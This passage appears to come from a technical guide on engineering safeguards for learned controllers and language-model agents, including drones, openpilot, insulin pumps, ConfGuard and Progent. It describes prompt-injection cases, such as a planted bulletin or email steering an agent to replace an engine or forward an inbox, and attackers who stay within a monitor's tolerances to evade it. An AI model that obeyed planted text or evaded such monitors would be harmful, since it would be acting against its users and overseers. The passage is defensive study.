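2. It compares the new estimate with the reference. Remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one cycle per cycle. (Estimates stop at a cap of 125, where they may stay level.) If the new estimate breaks these limits by more than a set tolerance, a person takes over and the estimate stays out of the history.
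3. After the agent writes its work order, the code adds a margin of about 28 cycles on either side of the estimate. The right answer is "maintain now" if the whole range is below 25 cycles, "no action" if it is all above 60, and "inspect" otherwise. If the agent chose differently, it gets one retry, and then a person decides.

Step 3 checks the agent's decision because the agent can report the estimate truthfully and still order the wrong action. In the paper's example, an engine has an estimated 70 cycles left, and a planted service bulletin tells the agent to order its immediate replacement. The agent reports the 70 truthfully and orders the replacement. The estimate's range is 42 to 98 cycles, so the code expects an inspection and rejects the order.

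The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on simulated jet engines when the agent was a 14-billion-parameter open model. "Origin checks" is a monitor the team built for comparison, of the kind described in the previous section.

| Defence | Planted text changes the urgency | Planted text changes another field, such as a part number | Altered sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt only | 29 | 18 | 54 |
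| Origin checks | 29 | 0 | 54 |
| ConfGuard, step 3 only | 0 | 18 | 88 |
| ConfGuard | 0 | 16 | 12 |
| ConfGuard and origin checks | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Arunkumar and colleagues point out that the zeros in the first column hold by construction, since they count an attack as successful only if the urgency differs from the one that step 3 enforces. The 88 is the most useful number. Step 3 relies on the network's estimate, so it forces the agent to act on a false estimate even where the agent would have cautiously chosen an inspection.

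Origin checks and physics checks cover different gaps, so it is worth running both, though they overlap in places. Arunkumar and colleagues say that the two reject disjoint sets of calls, which is too strong. The last column supports half of the claim, since origin checks accept an altered sensor reading that arrives from the proper source through the proper tool. The monitor they built tracks whether individual arguments came from retrieved text, and it let the planted bulletin change the urgency. FIDES, with a strict policy, would block that order too, because the agent wrote it after reading untrusted text.

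The team also tested the sensor checks on 10,196 stretches of engine data against an attacker who knows the tolerances. With one attempt, this attacker could cause a false "maintain now" on 4.6% of healthy stretches, compared with 52.9% when the code only checked that the estimate fell within a fixed range. A statistical anomaly detector did perfectly against a fixed attack, but an attack tuned to stay under its threshold succeeded on 50.4%.

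A patient attacker does much better, reaching a false "maintain now" on 63.8% of healthy stretches by moving each estimate only as far as the tolerance allows, which shifts the history that later estimates have to match. Updating the reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles cut this to 48.0%, but every 50 cycles gave 65.5% because the reference was out of date. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a full repair needs a reference the attacker cannot write to. ConfGuard has no such reference, because its history comes from the same network and sensors as the estimate under test. It limits how fast an attacker can corrupt the process model, but stopping the corruption would still require a separate measurement.

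Evidence beyond simulated engines is limited. The only real machine tested was a metro train's air compressor, which had two recorded failures. On the compressor, the checks cut false "maintain now" orders from 99.8% to 10.4% of healthy stretches, but an attacker could still hide 18.3% of approaching failures.

### What to do when the paths disagree

The designers first have to decide how large a gap between readings counts as a disagreement. Suppose two altimeters are each accurate to 0.3 metres and take their readings 0.2 seconds apart while the drone descends at 2 metres per second. Untampered readings can then differ by up to 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 metre. An attacker can shift one reading by about that much without causing a disagreement, so the drone's minimum height has to allow for it.

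When the sensing paths disagree, the more cautious report should usually take priority, so that the network can add caution but never remove it. For UCA-05, either the vision model or the thermal sensor can raise an alert, and neither can cancel the other's. For a drone leaving its route, both position measurements must show that the move is allowed.

This rule fails when caution is dangerous. For example, braking hard on a motorway for a phantom like Khan's can cause a crash. In such cases the designers need a third measurement, or a response that is acceptable whichever reading is correct, such as slowing gradually. They can also hand control to a simpler controller, which the next section covers.

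Letting either path raise an alert also adds up their false alarms. If the vision model produces two a night and the radar six, the operator gets up to eight. In return, the chance of missing an intruder falls, but how far depends on the attacker. These figures are illustrative:

| Intruder | Vision model misses | Thermal sensor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
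| Adversarial patch | 95% | 5% | 4.75% |
| Patch and insulating blanket | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

Multiplying the two rates assumes that misses are independent for a given kind of intruder. The common mistake is to quote the first row as the system's security.

A monitor can also easily exceed its false-alarm target. ConfGuard first set its tolerances from individual stretches of data, aiming to send 5% of normal cases to a person. A version that used only the last five estimates sent 14%, because a rejected estimate stays out of the history, so the code compares the next one with an old reference and may reject it too. Calibrating on complete machine histories fixed this, but it takes at least 19 machines for a 5% target. Raising the target from 5% to 20% in the same version did little to limit the patient attacker, whose reach fell only from 86.8% to 77.5%, while the expected cost of escalation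 rose from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision.

Simple sensors can also be attacked. Someone can jam a radar or fake a satellite signal without knowing anything about neural networks. A separate path forces the attacker to carry out two different attacks at the same place and time, but it doesn't make the measurement secure. Even this protection requires that a missing reading count as a disagreement, or the attacker could just block the sensor's readings. However, this rule lets an attacker cause disagreements on purpose, a problem discussed in the section on testing.

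### Non-AI safety functions in the standards

Functional safety is the engineering discipline concerned with equipment that keeps a machine in a safe state, such as an emergency shutdown system. Its established standards mostly don't cover AI, and some forbid it, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. The report's scope includes using non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that an AI controls. Its chapter on architecture covers ways to detect when to switch away from the AI, supervision that keeps behaviour within safe limits, and redundancy, including ensembles, in which several models contribute to an answer. Ensembles have the weakness described above if one crafted input reaches all their models.

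TR 5469 is a technical report that gives guidance, not requirements, so an engineer can cite it to support a separate non-AI path, but it doesn't oblige anyone to build one. It mainly covers AI inside safety functions. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to go further. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's project page, Part 1 sets requirements and keeps non-AI safety functions in scope. BSI, the British standards body, says the work also includes general considerations on how security threats affect safety. The series was still in development in spring 2026. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a set of worked examples, closed on 11 April.

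### Quantities with no simple sensor

The constraint applies only to quantities a simple instrument can measure. The table sorts the questions that the drone system's hazards depend on. The statuses are illustrative and use the same grading as before.

| Question | Simple path | Status of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How high is the drone? | Three altimeters that work in different ways, and a vote | Measured; the vote itself is enforced |
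| Where is the drone? | Ranging from masts on the base, and a speed check | Measured; a slow drift within the tolerance gets through |
| Is anything moving across this stretch? | Radar, thermal or buried vibration sensors | Measured, with false alarms from animals |
| Is this person an intruder? | None; a tag reading stands in for it | Aspiration |
| Is this activity hostile? | None | Aspiration |
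| Does this message contain something secret? | None; labels stand in for it | Aspiration |

The first three questions are about distance, position and movement. The others are about identity, intent and meaning, which is usually why the designers chose a learned model. Nearly every question for the calendar and payment agents is of this second kind. Their closest equivalent to a separate sensor is a record that planted text can't alter, such as the bank's list of saved payees.

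A simple sensing path can limit the harm from a learned model's mistake even when it can't provide the right answer itself. If the radar detects a body, a mistake by the vision model can't remove that body from the operator's screen. The model can still mislabel it, for example as a deer, but the operator can check the video and decide. An intruder in a convincing uniform with a copied tag would get past both the radar and the operator.

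## Limits on what the controller can make actuators do

Some attacks will get past every check on inputs, as an intruder with a good uniform and a copied tag does. For the next group of constraints, the analyst therefore assumes that the network is fully deceived and asks what its worst command could do.

1. In the control structure, replace each learned part with an attacker who knows every limit in the system.
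2. List the commands that part can send, with the full range of each.
3. For each hazard, find the sequence of commands that reaches it soonest, starting from the worst state that normal operation permits.
4. Set limits so that this sequence takes longer than something outside the network needs to notice and intervene.

The resulting constraint doesn't depend on how the attack works, so the same limit covers a patch, a planted sentence and an attack nobody has thought of yet. But a limit can only restrain commands, so it doesn't address the missing alert in UCA-05.

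### Kinds of limit

The examples here are illustrative. The last column matters most, because a deceived controller keeps everything the limit leaves open.

| Limit | Example | What a deceived controller can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | The drone flies at 10 m/s at most | Fly the wrong way at 10 m/s |
| Rate of change | The drone accelerates at 4 m/s² at most | Build up speed towards an obstacle |
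| Duration | A mission command expires after 60 seconds | Send it again |
| Total | Detours take at most 50 seconds between passes | Spend all 50 seconds while the intruder crosses |
| Geofence | The drone stays within 225 metres of its route | Anything inside the fence |
| Interlock | The rotors can't start while the battery hatch is open | Start them once someone closes it |

Analysts tend to set the first two limits and forget to limit the total. An insulin pump that never exceeds its maximum rate can still deliver a dangerous amount over a night. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, tested this with OpenAPS, open-source software that measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and doses insulin automatically. They temporarily altered values inside the controller, keeping them within the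 ranges it accepts. Although OpenAPS has a built-in maximum threshold, 33.9% of 8,820 simulated runs became hazardous. In about 7% of the hazardous runs, the hazard began before they altered any values. The same reasoning about totals applies to an agent that can spend money, which the next section covers.

### A geofence and its margin

A geofence keeps the drone inside a boundary, so the flight control system has to start braking before the drone gets there. At speed *v*, with braking *b* and a delay *t* before the brakes act, the drone needs

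*v t + v²/(2b)*.

At 10 m/s, with 4 m/s² of braking and a 0.3-second delay, the drone needs 3 + 12.5 = 15.5 metres to stop. If the position reading can be wrong by 3 metres, the drone must start braking 18.5 metres from the fence. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at the 15 m/s used in the earlier detour calculation, the drone needs 32.6 metres plus the position error.

The 15.5-metre distance is correct only if the drone holds its speed during the delay, but a deceived controller would accelerate. If it can command 4 m/s² towards the fence, the drone covers 3.2 metres in those 0.3 seconds and reaches 11.2 m/s, from which it needs another 15.7 metres to stop. The total is 18.9 metres, or 21.9 with the position error. An engineer can either accept the larger margin or enforce the speed limit separately, so that the drone can't exceed 10 m/s. The calculation should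 also include wind, since a gust that cuts the available braking to 3 m/s² increases the original 15.5 metres to 19.7.

All of these figures are distances from the fence to the drone's *reported* position, which a spoofed satellite signal can change. Suppose the drone is hovering 20 metres inside the fence and an attacker shifts the reported position inwards by 2 metres per second. The flight control system detects an inward drift and corrects it by flying outwards at the same speed. After 100 seconds the drone is 180 metres beyond the fence, but its reported position has hardly moved, so the fence check has passed every time. The attack requires no command from the agent, so even a perfect filter on the agent's output would not prevent it.

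The geofence therefore needs the position cross-checks from the previous section and a rule for when they fail. A drone can estimate its own movement from its accelerometers and gyroscopes, but the error grows. If the error grows by a metre every second, a drone with 60 metres to spare has a minute to land or return. If it lands, its stretch goes unwatched and somebody could pick it up, and both are also hazards on the blue team's list.

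### The Simplex arrangement

Braking at the right moment is one case of a general design called Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In Simplex, an untrusted controller operates the system as long as a simple, trusted controller could still keep it safe. The phrase "run time assured" in the title of Hobbs and colleagues' wingman study refers to the same family of designs.

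The engineers first work out the recoverable set *R*, which contains every state from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on. For the fence, a state is in *R* if the drone has room to stop. Then, at every check:

1. The switching code reads the current state *x*, here position and speed.
2. It works out Reach(*x*), every state the drone could enter before the next check, whatever the network commands.
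3. If all of Reach(*x*) lies inside *R*, the network's command goes through.
4. If any of it lies outside, the trusted controller takes over.

Suppose the drone is in *R* now. If the check passes, the drone will still be in *R* at the next check. If the check fails, the trusted controller takes over from a state in *R*, where by definition it can keep the drone safe. This proof does not depend on how the network chooses its commands.

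Actuator limits make this arrangement less intrusive because they shrink Reach(*x*). With 4 m/s² of outward acceleration available to the network, the trusted controller must take control 18.9 metres from the fence, compared with 22.6 metres at 8 m/s².

The guarantee needs an accurate state reading, a model that covers the worst wind and the weakest braking, and a trusted controller that works from any state in which it has to take over. It also needs a rule for handing control back to the learned controller. Without a gap between the thresholds for taking over and handing back, the two controllers will alternate at the boundary.

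### Shields

A shield checks each proposed action against a formal specification and replaces any that could lead to a violation. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shielding for reinforcement learning in 2018. Engineers describe the system as a finite set of states and actions, and a program works out in advance which actions are safe in each state.

A drone flies towards a fence along a line of cells. Its speed is 0 to 3 cells per step and can change by at most 1 each step. The program starts with every state inside the fence and deletes those from which every action crosses it. The first pass deletes the state one cell from the fence at speed 3, because the drone's next speed is at least 2. It keeps the state two cells away at speed 3, because the drone can slow to 2 and end the step just inside the fence. But the drone would still be moving at speed 2 there, and the first pass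 deleted that state, so the second pass also deletes the state two cells away. The program repeats the passes until one deletes nothing.

The shield then permits only actions that lead to a surviving state. If the drone is four cells from the fence at speed 2, it may hold its speed but may not accelerate to 3. Accelerating would leave it one cell inside the fence, and it needs three cells to stop from that speed. The shield blocks the action while the drone can still avoid crossing the fence, as the earlier rule on departures did for the 90-second limit.

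The finite description has to include everything the real drone might do. If a gust can carry the drone an extra cell and the model leaves that out, the shield will approve fatal actions even when it follows the model correctly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about run-time monitors, whose validity depends on how physical states are translated into the symbols they check. It adds that some properties can't be monitored because they depend on hidden physical states or on the future, or take too long to evaluate.

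An alternative is to keep the continuous equations of motion and prove the monitor correct from them. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) does this with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, which generates the check together with its proof. The case studies are a water tank, trains, road traffic and a collision-avoiding robot. The extended models include sensor uncertainty and actuator disturbance, which correspond to the 3-metre position error and the gust in the fence calculation.

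### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the network, a shield replaces an action, and a control barrier function changes the command only as much as needed to keep the system safe. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the modern form of control barrier functions in the 2010s.

The engineer writes a function *h* of the state that is zero or more wherever the system is safe. The filter then requires, at every moment,

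*dh/dt ≥ −α h*,

where *α* is a positive constant. The margin *h* may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. Of all the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to what the network asked for.

For the fence, let *d* be the distance left after subtracting the delay and the position error. The spare distance is

*h = d − v²/(2b)*.

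If the network asks for an acceleration *a* towards the fence, then *h* changes at the rate −*v* − *va/b*, and the inequality becomes

*a ≤ b (α h / v − 1)*.

With the drone at 10 m/s, *b* = 4 and *α* = 0.5 per second, the limits are:

| Distance left, *d* (m) | Spare distance, *h* (m) | Highest acceleration towards the fence (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5 | 40 | 4 |
| 32.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 22.5 | 10 | −2 |
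| 12.5 | 0 | −4 |

Far from the fence, the filter doesn't restrict the network's commands. From 32.5 metres, the drone can't speed up, and by 12.5 metres the filter requires full braking. A larger *α* would let the drone keep its speed for longer and brake later.

The filter's guarantee requires that the actuators can always deliver a command that satisfies the inequality. Full braking normally satisfies it here, but if wind reduces braking to 3 m/s², a drone 12.5 metres from the fence needs 16.7 metres to stop, so the guarantee fails and the drone overshoots the fence by 4.2 metres. An engineer can write *h* on one line for a drone and a fence, but for an aircraft with many interacting limits, finding any *h* that works may be hard. If a second neural network supplies *h*, someone has to prove properties of that network too.

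### openpilot's safety code

openpilot is open-source driver assistance software from the company comma.ai. A device with a camera runs neural networks that steer the car and control its speed, while the driver supervises. The commands reach the car through a separate interface called Panda, which carries its own safety code.

comma.ai's documentation page, *Safety*, lists two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control at once, by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. And the car must not alter its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely, so the software constrains the actuators. For steering, the limits come from an ISO standard and mean that maximum actuation takes 0.9 seconds to move the car a metre sideways.

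The company's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* says that none of this functional safety depends on the neural network or anything else running on the device. The company invites users to experiment with the models but to leave the Panda code and the driver monitoring alone. People who publish modified versions may change the safety code only if the full set of safety tests still passes, and they lose the right to the openpilot name. This design is close to Anderson's reference monitor, with a small, separate checker that the network can't rewrite.

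The post also states the assumption that in a car with a supervising driver, "doing nothing is always a safe option". The checker can therefore suppress any command and leave control to the driver. A drone flying at 10 m/s doesn't have this safe option, and neither does a car without a driver.

The enforced constraint limits how quickly the trajectory changes. The driver still has to prevent the crash, and whether that works depends on time. Researchers commonly take 2.5 seconds as the average time a driver needs to notice a problem and respond. If constant acceleration moves the car 1 metre sideways in 0.9 seconds, it moves the car 7.7 metres in 2.5 seconds, which is about two lanes.

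### Attacks that stay within the limits

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, tested what an attacker can do without exceeding such limits. Their attacker uses malware in the car to read its internal messages and change commands on their way to the actuators. This attack doesn't deceive the network, but that makes no difference to the limits because the same commands arrive either way.

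The researchers used an STPA-style hazard analysis to choose when to attack. A table lists the contexts in which each command is unsafe: accelerating when the car ahead is less than two or three seconds away and getting closer, braking at speed with a clear road, and steering towards a lane edge that is within 10 centimetres. The malware waits for one of these contexts, then sends the corresponding unsafe command. It limits acceleration to 2 m/s², braking to 3.5 m/s² and steering changes to 0.25 degrees to avoid triggering any checks.

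The experiments ran openpilot in the CARLA driving simulator with four traffic scenarios, six types of attack, three starting distances and 20 repetitions of each combination, for 1,440 runs in total. A simulated driver responded 2.5 seconds after an alert or a visible anomaly.

| Attack | Runs | Hazard | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and duration | 14,400 | 39.8% | 22.9% |
| Random start, lasts 2.5 seconds | 1,440 | 53.5% | 35.8% |
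| Start, duration and values chosen from the context | 1,440 | 83.4% | 44.5% |

In 1,197 of the 1,201 hazardous runs in the last row, openpilot raised no alert, and its forward collision warning never came on. Steering was the worst case. Every run that steered right ended in an accident. The car left its lane an average of 1.4 seconds after the attack began, but the driver needs 2.5 seconds to respond. Steering left caused only one accident in 240 runs, because the simulated road curved left and the guardrail was on the right.

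These results are from 2022 and an old version of openpilot, and the design of the experiment inflates or limits them. The Panda checks don't run in the simulator, so the researchers imposed Panda's limits on their own attack and assumed that real Panda code would have passed it. They left out the car's own automatic emergency braking. They also counted stopping for no reason on an empty road as a hazard, which accounts for many hazardous runs without an accident. The steering result is harder to discount because it follows almost directly from the 0.9-second and 2.5-second figures.

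### Why the limits can't simply be tighter

A steering limit low enough to make a fully deceived network harmless on a straight road is too low for an ordinary motorway bend. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.7-metre lane, has 0.9 metres on each side. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to intervene, the sideways acceleration *a* must satisfy ½ *a* × 2.5² ≤ 0.9, which gives about 0.3 m/s². But a car at 30 m/s on a bend with a radius of 500 metres needs 1.8 m/s² to stay on the road.

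Braking has the same conflict. openpilot limits braking to 3.5 m/s², at which a car travelling at 30 m/s takes 129 metres to stop, compared with 56 metres at 8 m/s². The lower limit protects against a false emergency, in which the car brakes for nothing with a lorry behind it, but it also prevents the car from braking hard enough in a real one.

Designers can avoid this problem by keeping the network's limit tight and giving the emergency manoeuvre to a separate, simple controller with its own sensor. Automatic emergency braking works this way in some cars. It divides the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed and brakes hard if the result is too small. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same circle of researchers, compared several such arrangements on a newer version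 of openpilot. The team rebuilt Panda's limit checker in software and reproduced the effect of adversarial patches by injecting errors into the network's output for the distance to the car ahead, the curvature of the lane, or both. Without any intervention, all 360 runs ended in an accident. The table shows the percentage of accidents prevented.

| Intervention | False distance | False curvature | Both |
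|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40 | 48 | 69 |
| Driver and limit checker | 45 | 46 | 38 |
| Emergency braking that uses the attacked data | 19 | 40 | 26 |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100 | 41 | 42 |
| Driver, limit checker and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100 | 53 | 52 |

The first column is this section's best evidence for the separate sensing path. The same braking logic prevents 19% of accidents when it relies on the attacked distance and 100% when it uses an independent sensor, though in the simulator that sensor is always right. In the second column, nothing prevents much more than half of the accidents, because emergency braking isn't designed for a car that is leaving its lane. A driver who reacts faster helps more. With a reaction time of 1 second, the driver alone prevented 78%.

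In the last column, a driver alone did better than a driver with more protection. Chen and colleagues partly explain this by priorities, since emergency braking outranked the driver in their set-up and overrode steering that would have saved the car. That can't explain the 38% for the driver and the limit checker, where emergency braking was off. A checker that also restricted the driver's corrections could produce such a gap, but the study doesn't discuss the figure. Anyone who adds a limit should at least test that it applies to the network's commands and not to the driver's corrections.

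The drone's fence creates the same problem. If a helicopter approaches while the drone is near the boundary, the safe move may be to leave the fenced area, which a strict fence forbids. The designers can decide in advance which constraint takes priority, for example by setting a soft inner fence that a collision-avoidance controller may cross and a hard outer fence that nothing may cross.

### Monitors built from unsafe control actions

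A fixed limit treats 2 m/s² of acceleration the same on an empty road and 10 metres behind a lorry. A better rule could use the attackers' table of contexts to block a command in the contexts where it is unsafe.

The group had built such a monitor a year earlier. The 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues starts from STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, and turns unsafe control actions for an insulin controller into rules that software can check:

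1. Name the accidents and hazards. Too much insulin makes blood glucose fall, which can cause seizures or death, and too little lets it rise.
2. Choose the observable quantities: blood glucose, the insulin still active in the body, and how fast each is changing.
3. Combine ranges of these quantities with the four commands (increase, decrease, stop or keep the insulin rate) and mark the combinations that lead to a hazard.
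4. Write each marked combination in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities over time.

Under the first of the 12 rules, the controller must not decrease insulin if glucose is above target and rising while active insulin is falling and below a threshold *β₁*. The analysis supplies the form of the rule but not the value of *β₁*. The researchers learned each patient's thresholds from simulated faults, using a procedure that sets them as tightly as the hazardous examples permit.

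The monitor was tested on two simulators, with 10 virtual patients and 8,820 faulty runs on each. Its F1 scores were 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.84 and 0.87 for the same rules without learned thresholds and 0.73 and 0.41 for a monitor built from general medical guidelines. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hazards the monitor catches. On average, alarms came about two hours before the hazard. The thresholds are specific to each patient. With thresholds learned from other patients, the monitor missed 21% to 28% of the hazardous samples for the three patients reported.

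Detecting a hazard turned out to be much easier than preventing it. The researchers attached the same simple response to four monitors:

| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|
| STPA-style rules with learned thresholds | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Model of the patient's glucose | 4.3% | 123 |

The response to an alarm either stops the insulin or delivers the maximum. A pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, which the researchers name as one reason why prevention stayed low. In Simplex terms, a patient with too much active insulin has left the recoverable set, and an accurate alarm no longer helps, so the limit on total insulin is especially important for a pump.

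*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) improves the response. A neural network trained to respect the safety rules predicts the patient's glucose, and a planning algorithm finds a sequence of doses that returns it to the target range in time. In simulation this mitigated 92.8% of hazards, compared with 50.9% for a rules-only method and 52.7% for a data-only one. But the safety engine now contains a learned model, so how well its constraint holds has to be measured, whereas a plain cap on the dose is enforced.

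Both studies assume that the monitor receives true sensor data and that nobody can tamper with it. Both test against faults that the researchers chose in advance. A monitor's thresholds are also limits, and the 2022 attack on openpilot shows what an attacker who knows the limits can do.

### When the safe response opens a door

Interlocks and fallbacks change the state of the system, and an attacker can use the new state. Earlier sections covered a physical example, in which a jammer sends the drones home. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a digital one. When equipment in an industrial plant develops a fault, the prescribed response may include running diagnostics, switching a controller to maintenance mode or connecting a machine that is normally isolated. Each of these can make a software flaw exploitable when it wasn't before.

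Podder and colleagues combine three kinds of diagram that different teams usually keep separate: the steps an attacker can take, the way faults spread, and the sequence of safety responses. A planning program searches the combined diagrams for a path to a critical failure. They applied the method to a standard simulated chemical plant with a real network of virtual machines. The critical failure was unreachable through attacks and faults alone. When safety responses were included, the program found a path in which an attack causes a fault, the response to the fault enables a second attack, and that attack causes the failure. They then carried out every step on the test bench. The method covers only known vulnerabilities and the responses that experts have written into the model, and the study included only one plant and no learned controller. The result is still relevant to the fallbacks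 in this section, since each is a safety response that may give an attacker a new opening.

As an illustration, one constraint for the drone system is that a drone in fallback should refuse any command, connection or software update that it would refuse in normal flight. Without this constraint, an attacker could spoof the drone's position, wait for it to land itself in a recovery mode, and take control through the maintenance link.

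### What the guidance for industrial plants asks

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) addresses companies that run power stations, water works and similar plants. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, put their names to the document on 3 December 2025. Several of its recommendations match the mechanisms described here:

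- Limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.
- Provide failsafe mechanisms that revert to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to do so.
- Establish safe operating bounds for devices.
- Where AI updates control logic, add points for human intervention, based on safety thresholds or alternative sensors.

The second item outlines the Simplex arrangement, but the plant's operators must still work out whether its conventional automation can recover from the state in which it takes over. CISA is blunter about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants because they can invent plausible but false information. For the drones, this means the agent may propose a mission, but the flight control system must enforce the geofence.

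The advice on human involvement comes with a warning that problems can escalate before operators notice. A person can respond in time to a chemical process that takes an hour to drift, or to an insulin monitor that gives two hours' notice. In the openpilot figures, a steering command can take the car out of its lane in 1.4 seconds, so only an automatic mechanism is fast enough to intervene.

### Grades for the constraints

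| Constraint | Status | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| No command takes the drone above 10 m/s | Enforced | The flight control system, and a true speed reading |
| The drone's reported position stays inside the fence | Enforced | Braking of at least 4 m/s² in the worst wind |
| The drone itself stays inside the fence | Measured | Position cross-checks, which a slow drift can still defeat |
| openpilot's network can't command more than 2 m/s² of acceleration | Enforced | Panda, unless someone sends commands from beyond it |
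| A deceived network can't steer the car out of its lane before the driver reacts | Measured, and false in most of the simulated attacks | The driver |
| The insulin controller causes no hazard | Measured | Simulated faults, with true sensor data and no adaptive attacker |

The fence is enforced only on the drone's reported position, so the drone itself can leave the fenced area if an attacker spoofs that position. A safety case that rules this out would be wrong.

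## Least-privilege access to tools

An agent built on a language model acts through its tools, so limiting its tool calls limits what it can do, much as a geofence limits where a drone can fly. In one loss scenario, an attacker plants an instruction in an email, and the agent reads it and uses its own email tool, with valid credentials, to send the attacker the user's inbox. Every component works as specified, and the mail server receives an authentic request. The unsafe control action is sending an email that the user's task does not call for.

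As with actuators, the analyst can assume that the attacker chooses every command. Let *N* be the calls that the current task needs. The constraint is that each task gets only the calls in *N*, for only as long as it needs them, and that a checker outside the model refuses any other call the agent's tools would accept. Even an attacker who tricks the model then can't get a call outside *N* executed. Most of the difficulty lies in working out *N* and in dealing with attacks that use only calls in *N*.

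*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates five levels at which a designer can withhold privilege. The table applies these levels, plus duration as a sixth, to the drone system's agent for an operator's request to check a noise at the north gate. The entries are illustrative.

| Level | What the task needs | What the agent does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Send a mission, read detections | Email, settings, software updates |
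| Moment of the call | One mission after the request | New missions after the drone has reported back |
| Arguments | One drone, a point near the north gate | Other drones, other places |
| Data | Detections from that drone | The patrol routes of the swarm |
| Delegation | A helper model that summarises detections | Any tools for the helper |
| Duration | Ten minutes | Permissions left over for the next task |

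Developers tend to skip all six and give the agent every tool at the start because they want it to be flexible. Some then list the permitted tools in the prompt. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested this with three models. The strongest prompt, an explicit list with a direct prohibition, still left up to 37% of adversarial attempts unblocked. A proxy between the model and its tools cut the violation rate from between 48.5% and 68.5% to zero by hiding the tools the agent wasn't authorized to use and checking each call again when it arrived.

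The zero follows from the design because a call the proxy refuses cannot happen, so the 37% is the useful number. The proxy also assumes that the list of tools is accurate, and it doesn't cover an agent that passes work to another agent with broader rights.

### How a per-call policy works

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe one of the most fully worked-out systems of this kind. Their example starts with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's own Slack account. One of those recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. By the time the agent reads it, the policy holds four rules:

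| Tool | Allowed when |
|---|---|
| Search emails | The sender is Alice and the subject is "TODOs for the week" |
| Read recent emails | The agent asks for exactly 20 |
| Look up Slack details | Always |
| Send a Slack message | The recipient is the user's own account |

For each call, ordinary code does the following:

1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests any "forbid" rules first. If the arguments match one, it blocks the call.
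3. It tests the "allow" rules. If the arguments match one, the call goes through.
4. If nothing matches, it blocks the call.

The planted instruction leads the agent to call the email-sending tool. No rule covers that tool, so step 4 applies. The agent receives an error message with an instruction to continue the user's task, and it posts the summary. A rule can instead stop the agent or prompt the user.

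Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match text against a pattern, but they apply only to the arguments of the current call. The Slack rule does not restrict the message text, so an attacker could still influence the summary, though only the user would receive it.

Writing such rules by hand for every request would defeat the purpose of an agent, so in Progent a language model writes them. At the start, the model sees only the user's request and the list of tools, and it allows nothing except the search for Alice's email. The other three rules become necessary only when the to-do list arrives, through the same channel that an attacker's text would use.

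Progent handles this by comparing policies. Let *A(P)* be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A proposed policy *P′* is a narrowing if

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*,

and an expansion otherwise. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, looks for a call that *P′* allows and *P* does not. If none exists, the update takes effect at once. If one exists, the update waits for approval. Restricting Slack messages from anyone to the user's own account is a narrowing. Replacing one permitted payee with another is an expansion, even though the number of payees stays the same.

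The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if planted text has taken over the model that writes the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text in a tool result could lead Progent's updates to relax the rules. The solver protects against this only to the extent that whoever approves expansions is careful.

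### What Progent achieves

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of the rules. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and 1.0% against the agent with Progent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, Progent cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that the agent maintained its task completion on both.

In these tests the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. This is a harsh setting, and the solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing to the 1.0% attack success rate. That low rate depended on the rule-writing model, which mostly didn't propose rules that helped the attacker. The initial policy, without updates, had already cut attack success to 2.5%.

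Other teams' results are more mixed. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared Progent with their own defence. They ran the tests for the two AgentDojo rows below and took the other two rows from the papers that introduced those benchmarks. All figures are percentages, and task completion was measured without an attack.

| Test | Agent model | Attacks succeed, undefended | Attacks succeed, Progent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, Progent |
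|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 11.5 | 82.7 | 78.2 |
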